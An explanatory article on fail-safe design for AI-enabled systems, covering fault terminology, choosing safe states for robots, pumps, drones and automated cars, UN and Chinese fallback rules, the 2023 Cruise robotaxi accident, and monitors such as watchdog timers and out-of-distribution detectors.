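# Fail-safe design for AI-enabled systems: limiting the harm when the whole system fails

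## What it means for an AI system to fail safely

A fail-safe is a design feature that limits harm when a system stops working as intended. Trains had fail-safe brakes before computers existed. Compressed air holds the brakes off, and if a hose bursts or a carriage comes uncoupled, the pressure drops and a reservoir of air on the carriage automatically pushes the brakes on. Engineers now need something comparable for driverless cars, medical devices and other systems built around artificial intelligence (AI). These systems rely on a computer model that has learned from data to do work nobody could write out as rules, and the model can crash, lose its inputs or start producing nonsense.

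A learned model rarely operates alone. The AI component is the model together with the software that runs it. The surrounding system is everything that supplies the component's inputs, checks it or acts on its output. Most fail-safe measures belong to the surrounding system, because a component that has failed can't be relied on to recover by itself.

### Faults, failures, hazards and safe states

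Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. The usual definitions come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. A failure occurs when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a wrong part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. If a defective memory chip in a driverless car alters one of the model's stored numbers, the defect is the fault and the wrong number is the error. A failure occurs only if the car then does something wrong, such as not braking for a cyclist, and many errors never cause a failure.

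*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) defines faults to include design oversights and the failure of a component within a larger system. A car's camera can fail without the car failing, so the designer has a chance to keep a component failure from becoming a system failure.

A hazard is a condition of the system in which an accident can happen. The textbook chapter *Safety* gives the example of a delivery robot that drives too fast along a sidewalk while failing to recognize pedestrians. The robot may not hit anyone, but an accident now requires only a pedestrian in its path.

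A safe state is a condition that the system can enter after a failure and remain in with acceptable risk. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A safe state always carries some risk, so somebody has to decide how much is acceptable. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes that threshold as a social choice that varies with context, so the tolerable risk for the same aircraft differs between commercial and military use.

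### Giving up the task or carrying on

A fail-safe system reaches its safe state after a failure, usually by giving up the task. When the railway brake fails, for example, it stops the train. A fault-tolerant system keeps at least its basic functions going despite a fault. Many car engines, for example, have a "limp home" mode that lets the driver finish the trip at reduced speed. A fail-operational system continues the task after a failure for at least as long as it takes to reach a safe state. When a twin-engine aircraft loses one engine, the other keeps it flying until it reaches an airport.

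In practice, writers use these terms inconsistently. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) reviewed the automotive literature in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* and found many publications that use the terms without defining them. Of those that define "fail-operational", most use it to mean that the system keeps operating only until it reaches a defined state, while a smaller group use it to mean that full service continues indefinitely.

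Their own scheme is stricter. Let *f* be a combination of faults that are present together. The operability *o(f)* is 1 if the system is in a safe state and still provides its function, 0 if it is in a safe state but has stopped providing the function, and −1 otherwise. A second quantity compares the performance still available with the nominal performance expected of a fault-free system.

| Label | *o(f)* | Available performance |
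|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | 1 | at least nominal |
| Fail-degraded | 1 | below nominal |
| Fail-safe | 0 | function has ceased |
| Fail-unsafe | −1 | no safe state |

An aircraft flying on one engine would probably count as fail-degraded under this rule, because it has lost thrust. The label also applies to a particular combination of faults, not to the whole system. A system with *n* distinct faults has 2ⁿ possible combinations, so twenty faults, for example, give more than a million. Car engineers regularly assume that only one fault occurs at a time, which cuts the list to twenty but leaves the designer unable to claim anything about how the system behaves when several faults occur together.

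The label also depends on where one draws the boundary, so knowing that a part is fail-safe is little help in judging the machine that contains it. Stolte and colleagues give the example of an electronic steering system with two motors. When the first motor fails, it applies no torque, which makes that motor fail-safe. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if the second motor can supply all the torque the car needs, and fail-degraded if it can't.

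### Safety is not reliability

Reliability is about how seldom something fails, while safety is about harm. Leveson (2003), *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, illustrates the difference with a pressure tank. Raising the tank's burst pressure relative to its working pressure often introduces new dangers if the tank does rupture. The chapter *Safety* develops the example with a tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank burst less often, but when it does burst, the pressure inside may be much higher and the explosion worse. A relief valve lets gas out before the pressure becomes dangerous, so a tank with a valve and thinner, less reliable walls can be safer than one with thicker walls and no valve.

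Accidents also happen when nothing has broken. Leveson recounts one at a chemical reactor in England, where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should leave every control as it was and sound an alarm. When the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, it did as specified. But it had just added catalyst to the reactor and had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water, so that flow stayed low. The reactor overheated, the relief valve opened, and the contents escaped into the atmosphere.

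In this accident, the fail-safe itself created the hazard. The system was programmed to respond to a minor fault by changing nothing and calling a human, which sounds cautious and would have been harmless at most moments in that plant. Better components would not have helped. Leveson proposes changing the design so that the water valve must open before the catalyst valve.

Better accuracy is worth having in an AI component because it leaves the surrounding system fewer errors to catch, but it doesn't make the remaining errors less harmful. *Safety* criticizes work on machine learning for often going no further, treating a model's robustness to small changes in its input as if it were a safety strategy.

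### What counts as complete failure

An AI-based system fails completely when it no longer performs its function at all, because it gives no output or its output is unusable. A single mistake, such as misreading a road sign, is not a complete failure, since all learned models make mistakes. Avižienis and colleagues similarly distinguish partial failures of computer systems, which leave a degraded mode such as slow or limited service, from outages, which can mean no service.

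Complete failure takes three forms:

- **No output.** The program crashes, the power goes, or the network link to the model drops. The failure is plain to anything that expects an answer and does not get one.
- **Output that is worthless everywhere.** The model still runs, but nothing it produces is any use. An update might load the wrong file of learned numbers, or mud might cover the only camera. Answers keep arriving on time and in the right format.
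- **Loss of many units together.** One cause disables a whole fleet, or every customer's copy of a service. Engineers speak of a common-cause failure when one cause takes out several supposedly separate parts.

That last form of failure has already occurred on a large scale in ordinary software. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, an outage that Bloomfield and Rushby list among recent failures of whole systems rather than components. Robotaxi outages have followed a similar pattern. If the fallback (whatever takes over when the AI component is lost) is a small team of people on call, it may be adequate for one stranded vehicle but useless for a thousand.

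### Why AI complicates the classic approach

The railway brake works because its designers knew in advance that air could leak out, and they made the leak itself apply the brakes. For more complicated machines, engineers use failure mode and effects analysis, in which they list the ways each part can fail and trace the effects of each failure.

Learned components are hard to analyze this way. The National Academies explain that conventional parts come with a written specification, but a learned component's specification is its training data, and no one can collect data for every possible input. The list of failure modes is therefore always incomplete. Their report mentions a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background. An analyst would be unlikely to list "bear on grass" as a failure mode beforehand. Many AI systems also work in what engineers call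 open worlds, such as public roads, where new kinds of objects keep appearing.

An AI component can also fail silently, meaning that it gives wrong output with no error signal. A neural network returns an answer in the usual form whatever the camera shows it, often with high confidence. (The older term "fail-silent" means nearly the opposite. A fail-silent part stops giving output when it fails, which other parts can detect.) Present methods for flagging unfamiliar inputs are imperfect. According to the National Academies, one reason is that a network learns only the features its training task required, so an object can look familiar even if it is new in some respect that never varied in the training data. Monitors, the components that watch for failure and trigger the fallback, will miss some cases for the same reason.

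Finally, many of the tasks people now hand to AI cannot safely be stopped partway through. A driverless car at highway speed cannot simply stop as a robot vacuum cleaner can, and it may have no driver to take the wheel. This problem predates AI, but AI extends it to many more machines. Among older technologies, Leveson contrasts nuclear plants, which can rely on shutdown as a primary safety measure, with aircraft, where shutting systems down is not always an option.

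Making the model more accurate is unlikely to remove the need for fail-safe design. The National Academies compare a 5 percent error rate, which they call excellent on the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet, with the failure rates below one in a billion that standards expect of critical subsystems. The comparison is rough, because the first rate counts mislabeled pictures and the second counts equipment failures. But the rates differ by a factor of fifty million, and a model with a hundredth of the errors would still leave a factor of half a million.

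Bloomfield and Rushby reach a similar conclusion through different reasoning. Conventional safety engineering relies first on avoiding faults, which requires a near-complete understanding of how a system works internally. They consider that infeasible for AI at present, so they focus on tolerating faults and managing failures. Other researchers put more trust in the model itself, relying on careful training, testing and built-in restrictions. Bloomfield and Rushby see merit in both approaches and acknowledge a weakness in their own. A guard that checks a self-driving car must perceive the other vehicles on the road, which usually takes AI as well, so a simple, trustworthy guard outside the AI is sometimes unavailable.

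### From detection to recovery

Bloomfield and Rushby use a model with four states: OK, error, safe failure and unsafe failure. A failed train that comes to a halt has failed safely, and staff can then take it out of service. A train crash is an unsafe failure. Since some failures will happen anyway, the fail-safe has to steer the system toward safe failure. It does this in five steps: detect the failure, choose a response, switch to the fallback, reach the safe state, and recover. NASA asks for a similar process in its spacecraft software, called fault detection, isolation and recovery, which ends in either continued operation or a safe shutdown.

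Detecting a failure, choosing a response and switching to it all take time. For example, a driverless shuttle might be moving at 15 meters per second when its AI component fails. If detection takes 0.3 seconds, the choice 0.1 and the switch 0.2, the shuttle travels 9 meters before it starts to brake. Braking at 5 meters per second squared adds another 22.5 meters. The total stopping distance of 31.5 meters may be fine on an empty road but far too long at a crossing.

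Each link can also fail. Suppose, again for illustration, that each of the first four works 99 percent of the time and that they fail independently. The whole chain then works about 96 percent of the time, so in roughly one failure in 25 the system never reaches the safe state. Independence is a generous assumption, because a power cut that stops the AI component may stop its monitor as well. Leveson points out that nuclear engineers could treat their protective barriers as independent because the barriers worked on different physical principles, and that replacing physical devices with software invalidates the assumption.

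The links can fail in different ways. Detection can miss a silent failure, or raise so many false alarms that operators switch it off. The chosen response can be wrong for the situation, as it was at the English reactor. A switch can hand control to a backup that failed weeks earlier without anyone noticing, because nobody had needed it. The final state can also be dangerous even when the response is carried out correctly, as when a vehicle brakes as designed but stops on a railway crossing.

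Recovery is easy to neglect because the immediate danger seems to be over by then. But a system that restarts by itself may encounter the same fault again. Some authors reviewed by Stolte and colleagues therefore require a fail-safe system to stay in its safe state until a further event, such as an external reset. If one cause has stopped a whole fleet, however, every vehicle may be waiting for the same few people to reset it.

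## Choosing the state the system should fail into

A fail-safe can steer a system toward a safe state only if designers have picked that state beforehand. They usually list candidates, such as power off, halted with the power on, running on a fixed setting, or parked out of the way, and then ask what harm each would do in the situations where a failure might occur. A state that is harmless in most situations can be disastrous in one, as at the English chemical reactor. Designers also have to ask whether the system can still get into the chosen state after the failure and stay there until help arrives.

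Getting to a safe state and staying in it both carry risk, and reducing one risk often raises the other. Suppose a driverless van develops a fault on a busy road. Its risk of causing an injury is roughly *a + bt*, where *a* is the risk from the stopping maneuver, *b* is the risk per minute it stands there, and *t* is the number of minutes before someone moves it. The numbers below are injuries per million such stops, invented for illustration.

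| Choice | *a* | *b* | Total after 3 minutes | Total after 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | 1 | 2 | 7 | 61 |
| Pull onto the shoulder, sensors working | 10 | 0.1 | 10.3 | 13 |
| Pull onto the shoulder, sensors damaged | 100 | 0.1 | 100.3 | 103 |

If the van's sensors are working, the shoulder is the better choice when the wait will be longer than about five minutes, but if they are damaged, that threshold rises to about 52 minutes. So the best state depends on what has failed and on how quickly a recovery crew can arrive, which the van's engineers may not control. In practice, designers seldom have figures this clear and often have to rank the options by judgment.

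### Halting, carrying on and falling over

For an industrial robot arm, halting is nearly always right, because the work can wait and the joints usually have spring-loaded brakes that clamp shut when the current stops. Designers still have to choose among the three kinds of halt in the machinery standard IEC 60204-1: cutting the power at once, braking under control and then cutting the power, and braking under control with the power left on. Cutting the power at once relies on the fewest working parts, but a fast arm may swing off its planned path, and a gripper that needs power to hold its load will drop it. A halted arm can also keep pressing a worker against a fixture, so someone needs a way to release the joints by hand.

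Switching off is a poor choice for an automated insulin pump. Its controller reads a glucose sensor every few minutes and adjusts the dose. If the sensor drops out, the pump could stop, repeat the controller's last dose, or return to a background rate preset by the patient and a doctor. Stopping prevents an overdose for a while, but these pumps normally carry only fast-acting insulin, and a person with type 1 diabetes who gets none can become dangerously ill within hours. The last dose may have been a large correction after a meal, and repeating it could push blood sugar too low. Commercial systems therefore commonly return to the preset rate. That rate does not account for what the controller delivered just before the failure, and a pump cannot remove insulin it has already delivered, so the patient also needs an alarm and another way to measure glucose.

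A drone that loses its radio link can hover, land where it is, fly home or carry on. Hovering keeps it in place but drains the battery, so it can't hover for long. Landing straight down ends the flight soonest, but the drone may come down on a road or in a crowd. Flying home requires a position fix and a clear route. The research review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, in which an onboard supervisor keeps following the pilot's last commands and changes them only as much as needed to keep the aircraft inside a permitted area. This gives the link time to come back, but the drone still needs somewhere to land if it doesn't.

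A two-legged robot falls when its power is cut because it needs a controller to keep correcting its balance. For example, if a 70-kilogram robot's center of mass drops by 0.8 meters, the fall releases about 550 joules, roughly as much as a 55-kilogram sack falling one meter. Kneeling or sitting is a safer state, but reaching it takes a few moments of power and a working balance controller. The kneeling routine therefore shouldn't depend on the AI component whose failure triggers it. If balance control itself has failed, the designer can only soften the fall or keep people far enough away that the robot doesn't land on them.

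### Where a car should stop

A car is stable once it has stopped, like the robot arm, but as with the drone, much depends on where it stops. An automated vehicle's safe state is usually called the minimal risk condition. The United Nations rules of 2026 use "mitigated risk condition", which is arguably better because stopping reduces the risk but doesn't necessarily minimize it. FAME's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023), an entry in a European vocabulary, lists reasons a trip might end this way, including a mechanical breakdown, a failure of the driving system, and a human driver who does not respond to a request. The car may also have left its operational design domain, the set of roads and conditions for which its makers designed the system.

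ISO 23793-1, an international standard (ISO, 2024), classifies stopping maneuvers for light vehicles. It separates stops in a traffic lane, where the car either brakes without steering or follows the lane, from stops on the shoulder. Leaving the road altogether is a more demanding option. Each option, from braking without steering to leaving the road, generally leaves the car in a safer place than the one before but needs more of the car to be working.

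| Stop | What must still work | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | Brakes | Drifting out of the lane on a bend, or a collision from behind |
| In the lane | Brakes, steering and some way to follow the lane | A collision from behind, or blocked traffic |
| On the shoulder | All of these, plus a view of any lane the car must cross | A collision on the way, or a shoulder that is too narrow |
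| Off the road | Nearly the whole driving system | A longer drive with a fault |

A car that has lost most of its abilities therefore tends to end up in the worst place. Zheng and colleagues review some attempts to weaken this link. One team tested a "Blind Safe Stop" for a power blackout that removes all external positioning. The car steers itself to a stop using only sensors that measure wheel speed and steering angle. Another team calculated stopping paths for a car whose power steering has failed, accounting for the limited steering force left.

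The right stop also depends on the kind of vehicle. *Minimal risk condition*, from the British standards body BSI, contrasts a car on a highway with a slow shuttle in a city. If the car has a minor sensor fault, it might move to the hard shoulder, slow gently and turn on its hazard lights. If the shuttle's forward lidar, which measures distance with laser light, is damaged, the shuttle might halt immediately. At low speed a sudden halt is unlikely to cause a serious rear-end collision, and moving on without the lidar could injure someone in front.

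Stopping can harm people other than those who might hit the car. A passenger having a heart attack needs a hospital, so an empty shoulder may be a bad place to stop. A stopped car can also delay an ambulance, and a stop that is tolerable for one vehicle blocks traffic when a whole fleet makes it, as robotaxi fleets did in San Francisco and Wuhan.

### Does the definition need a floor?

The best-known definition of the minimal risk condition comes from J3016, the standard for levels of driving automation from the engineering association SAE International. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) gives the definition at that time. If a vehicle can't finish its trip, or shouldn't, the fallback ends with the user or the driving system putting it in a condition that makes a crash less likely. The 2021 edition of J3016 changed this to a "stable, stopped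 condition", but neither version specifies where the vehicle should be.

J3016 uses the minimal risk condition to separate Level 3 from Level 4. At Level 3, the system drives, but a human must be ready to take over and is responsible for reaching the minimal risk condition if something goes wrong. At Level 4, the system must reach it without human help, so a company that calls its car Level 4 is promising that nobody inside needs to pay attention.

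Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, argued in a 2022 post for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society that this promise is meaningless unless the definition sets a minimum standard. J3016 allows the minimal risk condition to vary with the type and extent of the system's failure. If the term means whatever state the system can reach in its present condition, the system always reaches it, and any car that reliably stops somewhere counts as Level 4. This reading would eliminate Level 3, since its standard example has long been a car that stops when its driver doesn't respond but can't be relied on to reach the shoulder.

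To fix this, he splits the term in two. The attainable condition is the best state the car can reach given every constraint, including faults in its driving system. The expected condition is the state it should reach given the constraints of the road and the rest of the vehicle, ignoring any limitations of the driving system. The floor applies to the expected condition, so the car should stop outside active traffic lanes unless the road or the rest of the vehicle prevents it.

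Walker Smith tests the distinction on three cars that all stop in a traffic lane. One has a broken driveshaft and can't reach the shoulder. Another is stopped by a blizzard that has made the road impassable for everybody. Both have done everything a working driving system could do, so they meet the expectation. The third car has hit a deer and lost the sensors it would need to check for a clear path to the shoulder. Stopping in the lane may still be its best option, but it has fallen short of the expected condition because the failure is in the driving system itself.

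On this view, the shuttle in BSI's example has failed too. BSI counts the immediate halt as the shuttle's minimal risk condition, while Walker Smith would presumably call it only the attainable one, if the shuttle could otherwise have pulled out of traffic. Both agree that the shuttle should stop at that moment, but they disagree about whether its makers may record the stop as a success. Under Walker Smith's rule, a company cannot lower the standard for its car by leaving out a backup power supply.

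Walker Smith acknowledges that the proposal has a weakness, because someone must decide where the driving system ends and the rest of the vehicle begins. A brake actuator could belong to either, and a vehicle built from the start to drive itself may have no natural dividing line. J3016 already relies on such a line elsewhere, however, so the difficulty isn't new. A floor also doesn't settle which stop outside the lane is best. He had earlier proposed a hierarchy of stopping places for that purpose, from an active lane up to the front of a hospital emergency department. The industry has since done some work of this kind, including SAE's *AVSC Information Report on Automated Driving System-Dedicated Vehicle (ADS-DV) Stopped Conditions* (2025), which classifies stops for driverless vehicles.

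His argument for a floor is persuasive. A definition that every system meets is useless to a regulator or a buyer, and uncertainty about where to set the floor affects far fewer cases than having no floor does.

### The fallback duties in the UN rules

In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations voted for two sets of rules on automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 covers the same topics for a wider group that includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

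The rules divide driving features by whether they rely on a "fallback user", a person who must be ready to take over. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, a feature that relies on one must check that the person is ready before it hands over control. If nobody is available or the person doesn't respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a mitigated risk condition.

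A feature without a fallback user has to reach that condition by itself. An early draft of the official guidance suggested that such features could meet a lower standard, but SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposed correction, rejects this reading. When a vehicle leaves its operational design domain, features with and without a fallback user must both aim to stop in a safe location and comply with traffic rules.

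Beyond that aim, the rules leave the stop largely to the manufacturer. A proposal for GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* explains that they set out when a mitigated risk condition is required, but not how to reach it or where the vehicle should end up. Under the proposed guidance, the vehicle should come to a full stop with the parking brake on, and perhaps hazard lights. Possible end states include stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot. So the rules don't contain Walker Smith's floor, although the duty to aim for a safe location has a similar purpose.

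This freedom is deliberate. Regulation No. 185 covers vehicles from small four-wheelers to buses and heavy trucks, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a register of regulatory documents, and one stopping rule would suit few of them. The drafters also chose to rely more on each manufacturer's safety case than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. The general duties are similarly broad. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, quotes a requirement in the draft that the system "shall aim to mitigate" the severity of a collision it cannot avoid, and notes that the draft sets no numerical performance requirements.

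This freedom makes it harder for regulators to learn from bad stops. Manufacturers must report cases in which a vehicle failed to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needed one. But SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal on the reporting rules, points out that manufacturers need not report a vehicle that reached the condition in an unsafe place, and that the regulation doesn't define an unsafe place. A car that stops just beyond a blind bend could therefore be recorded as a success, at least if no collision follows. According to GlobalAutoRegs, in July 2026 the experts working on the guidance removed a passage about the choice of stopping place and postponed the question of stops that contribute to a later collision.

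More basic questions are also still open. In September 2026, Canada proposed requiring the system to select a mitigated risk condition as well as attempt to reach one. A group including Canada, the Netherlands and Norway asked for a clear duty to stop when there is too little time for a safe handover to the fallback user. The United Kingdom submitted a list of open questions, the first of which is how to define a mitigated risk condition. A working group will hold its first meeting in The Hague on December 7, 2026, and has until January 2029 to deliver amendments.

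China's mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, is more specific. If the driver of a Level 3 car fails to take over, the car must be able to change lanes and must aim for a safe stop at the roadside, GlobalAutoRegs reports. It may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. This resembles Walker Smith's floor but goes further in one respect, because Walker Smith would expect the human to get a Level 3 car out of traffic. It is weaker in another respect if "severe failure" includes failures of the driving system itself. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

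UN Regulation No. 185 will enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The United Nations (2026) still called it a draft in a formal notice to member countries dated July 30. It will count as adopted, and enter into force the same day, unless more than one-fifth of the countries in the agreement object within six months. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, published just after the vote, expected the UN rules to enter into force in about a month, which was too early for Regulation No. 185.

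The global regulation follows a different procedure. A vote on June 24 (Gardner, 2026, *UN automated driving regulation*) was enough to establish it, but the regulation doesn't bind manufacturers directly. Each participating country is then expected to begin its own process for bringing some or all of the text into national law, according to a US government notice in the Federal Register. As of early December 2026, the June vote alone therefore doesn't require any carmaker to meet the UN fallback duties. The European Union already has its own rules for fully automated vehicles, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

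### Reaching the safe state in finite time

The requirement that a vehicle must get somewhere safe, by a safe route, and stay there can be put in mathematical form. Zheng and colleagues define the set of valid fail-safe policies. In slightly simplified notation:

Π(σ) = { π | ∃ K < ∞ : xₖ ∈ S(σ) for 0 ≤ k ≤ K, and xₖ ∈ M(σ) for all k ≥ K }

The symbols have these meanings:

- σ is the mode, meaning the kind of situation the vehicle is in, such as "front camera lost" or "tire burst". The definition holds it fixed.
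- k counts time steps from the moment the fail-safe takes over, and xₖ is the state of the vehicle at step k, including its position and speed.
- S(σ) is the safe set, which contains every state that is acceptable in that mode. A state in which the car is touching another car lies outside it.
- M(σ) is the minimal-risk set, which contains the states that count as a minimal risk condition. It lies wholly inside S(σ).
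- π is a policy, a rule that turns what the system knows into commands for the brakes and steering. Π(σ) is the set of all policies that pass the test.
- K is the step by which the vehicle has arrived. The symbol ∃ means "there exists", ∈ means "is in", and K < ∞ means that K is finite.

A policy is valid if the vehicle reaches the minimal-risk set in finite time, never leaves the safe set on the way, and then stays in the minimal-risk set. Zheng and colleagues assume that the minimal-risk set is "control invariant", which means that from every state in the set, some command keeps the vehicle there. A car parked on a steep hill with a weak parking brake would violate this assumption, and so would a hovering drone if hovering counted as minimal risk.

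The illustrative shuttle from earlier needs 22.5 meters and 3 seconds to stop once the brakes are on, so with time steps of half a second, K is 6. If the lane is clear for that distance and a stop in the lane belongs to M(σ), braking in the lane is a valid policy. If a barrier stands 20 meters ahead and there is no room to steer around it, no policy is valid and Π(σ) is empty.

Zheng and colleagues call the states from which nothing can prevent a failure the inevitable failure set, so a fail-safe has to take over before the system enters it. To stay out of this set, the shuttle needed to be going no faster than about 14 meters per second at that distance from the barrier. The choice of safe state thus limits how a vehicle may drive even when nothing is wrong. Some planners enforce this limit by checking, as the vehicle moves, that a safe path to a stop still exists. The guarantee holds only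 if other road users behave as the planner's model assumes. If another driver breaks the traffic rules, the emergency stop could end in a collision.

The definition is less restrictive than it seems. It requires K to be finite but sets no upper limit, so a car that drove for three hours with a fault to reach a depot would satisfy it if the car stayed in the safe set. It also doesn't specify which states belong in M(σ). If a manufacturer includes every stationary state, a car that can only brake in its lane satisfies the definition, so Walker Smith's objection applies here too. Zheng and colleagues concede that current designs rarely connect these formal ideas to the regulators' definitions.

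Everything also depends on σ. The policy is valid for a particular mode, and the system has to know which mode it is in.

### The Cruise accident

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

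The best account of the causes is a report that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and published in January 2024, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent found that the car had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, to which the software responded by pulling over out of traffic. A side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view from the impact until the final stop, and the system briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating.

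Pulling over was a sensible response to program into the car. City officials had complained for months about robotaxis blocking traffic, and after a minor scrape the side of the road is usually a better place to wait than the middle. In the notation above, the car followed a policy that was valid for the mode "side impact, nobody nearby" when the actual mode was "person under the car", in which the only acceptable action was to stay still. The AI component had not failed completely, and the car could carry out the wrong response because it could still steer, brake and find the curb.

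A simpler car that always stopped where it was after a collision would have done less harm that night, but it would also have blocked live traffic after collisions as minor as a scraped mirror. The accident suggests that a system unsure of what it has hit should stay where it is until it finds out, though it doesn't show that stopping in the lane is the better rule in general. Moving can cause irreversible harm, while a car that waits can still move later.

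Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 to change how the software responded after a collision. The company estimated that, without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Road testing could easily miss such a rare fault.

Cruise's conduct after the accident hurt the company as much as the accident did. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permits on October 24, 2023, citing safety and misrepresentation. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise staff tried to show officials the full video the day after the accident, but that poor internet connections sometimes interfered and the staff did not volunteer that the dragging had happened. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude toward regulators. Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country, and its chief executive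 resigned. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency over incomplete crash reports and $500,000 to settle a criminal case over a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

The UN rules now call for verification that a driverless vehicle's driving system is in working order before the vehicle moves after a collision, unless it has to move sooner. A proposed clarification in the *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let an appropriate user take control in such a case. Under the clarification, a road safety agent, such as a police officer, may also be permitted to drive the vehicle manually. A check on the driving system alone might not have helped in San Francisco, though, because the Cruise car could still drive. The car would also have needed to check whether anyone was underneath.

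## Detecting that the AI component has failed

The Cruise car's response would have been reasonable after a side impact, but none had occurred. Most fail-safes for internal faults have the same weakness because they are what Zheng and colleagues call reactive, acting only after the system has observed a failure or reliably inferred one. They therefore depend on a monitor, and each kind of monitor detects only some kinds of failure.

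| Monitor | Input | Rule | Output | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat and watchdog timer | Regular signals from the software | A signal must arrive on time | A restart or a switch to the fallback | Wrong answers that arrive on time |
| Range and consistency check | The AI component's output and independent sensor readings | The output must be possible and must match the other readings | A rejected output or an alarm | Plausible errors, and faults that affect both sources |
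| Unfamiliar-input monitor | The AI component's input or its internal values | These must resemble the training data | A score, which becomes an alarm above a threshold | Mistakes on familiar inputs |

### No output: heartbeats and watchdogs

A heartbeat is a short signal that a program sends at regular intervals while running. A watchdog timer counts down and resets at each heartbeat. If it reaches zero, it triggers a preset response, such as restarting the computer or switching to the fallback. For example, if a model normally gives an answer every 50 milliseconds, a limit of 120 milliseconds allows one missing answer but not two in a row. The timer should run on separate hardware. According to documentation from CentOS, a Linux project, an external watchdog can respond even when the system it watches has frozen.

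A common mistake is to have a hardware timer send the heartbeat. The timer keeps running after the model's program has crashed, so the watchdog never triggers. If one task reads the camera, another runs the model and a third sends commands to the motors, the heartbeat should go out only when all three have reported.

A simple time limit misses a program stuck in a loop that sends heartbeats too fast. A windowed watchdog catches this because it rejects heartbeats that come too early as well as too late. AUTOSAR's *Specification of Watchdog Manager* (2020), part of a software standard for cars, has included windowed watchdogs since 2010, along with checks that program steps finish on time and run in the right order.

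Heartbeats do not test whether the model's answers are correct. A model that has loaded the wrong weights file can still send normal heartbeats. The system can partly address this by running a stored test image through the model every few seconds and comparing the result with the known answer. This would probably expose the wrong file, but it would not reveal mud on the camera.

### Impossible output: range and consistency checks

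A range check compares the output with limits set by physics or by the design. Suppose a camera model puts the car ahead at 40 meters and, a tenth of a second later, at 20 meters. The gap would have to be closing at 200 meters per second, so at least one of the two figures is wrong.

A consistency check compares the AI component's output with a reading from an independent sensor. If the camera model estimates a gap of 40 meters and the radar measures 12, something has failed, but the two readings alone don't show which source is wrong. A third sensor would allow a majority vote. Without one, the system can act on the more dangerous reading and brake as if the gap were 12 meters.

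Engineers can write down rules that check whether sensors agree and test those rules in the ordinary way, which they cannot do with a learned model. Setting the tolerance is difficult because radar and camera never agree exactly. A tolerance of half a meter would produce constant alarms, while one of ten meters would let an eight-meter error through. Heavy rain can also degrade several sensors at once, and they may then pass the check by agreeing on a wrong answer.

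The most serious gap in failure detection is objects the model misses. If the model overlooks a pedestrian, it outputs a list of objects without a pedestrian, which is plausible on any street. A second sensor helps only if it can also detect people reliably.

### Plausible but wrong output: monitors for unfamiliar inputs

Researchers use statistical methods to catch errors that look normal. An out-of-distribution detector measures how far a new input is from the training data. It may compare a simple property, such as an image's brightness, or the network's internal values as it processes the image. Models tend to make more mistakes on inputs unlike their training data, so a large distance is a reason to distrust the output. But because the detector measures only how unfamiliar an input is, it can flag an image the model reads correctly and miss an error on an ordinary one.

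The National Academies recommend that every learned component have its own monitor of this kind, but note that these monitors are hard to test. If engineers can collect examples of novel inputs, they will usually want to train the model on them, after which the inputs are no longer novel. A team can hold some examples back and measure how many the monitor catches, but that figure is valid only if the examples resemble the novel inputs the system will meet in use, which nobody can check before deployment. Zheng and colleagues find a similar gap in research on automated vehicles, where methods for handling physical hazards often have formal guarantees but methods for handling unfamiliar inputs rely mostly on testing.

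### SafeML in a vehicle platoon

SafeML is a monitor that compares the statistical distribution of new inputs with that of the training data. In *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025) combined SafeML with a Bayesian network, which links variables by conditional probabilities so that evidence about one changes the probabilities of the others. They tried the combination in a simulated platoon, a line of automated vehicles that follow a human-driven leader at a set distance.

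A neural network trained on a German collection of more than 50,000 traffic-sign images in 43 classes reads the speed-limit signs. SafeML compares each new image with the training images of the class the network predicted, since the true class is unknown on the road. It measures the Wasserstein distance between their pixel values separately for red, green and blue. If two distributions were piles of earth, this distance would be the least work needed to reshape one into the other.

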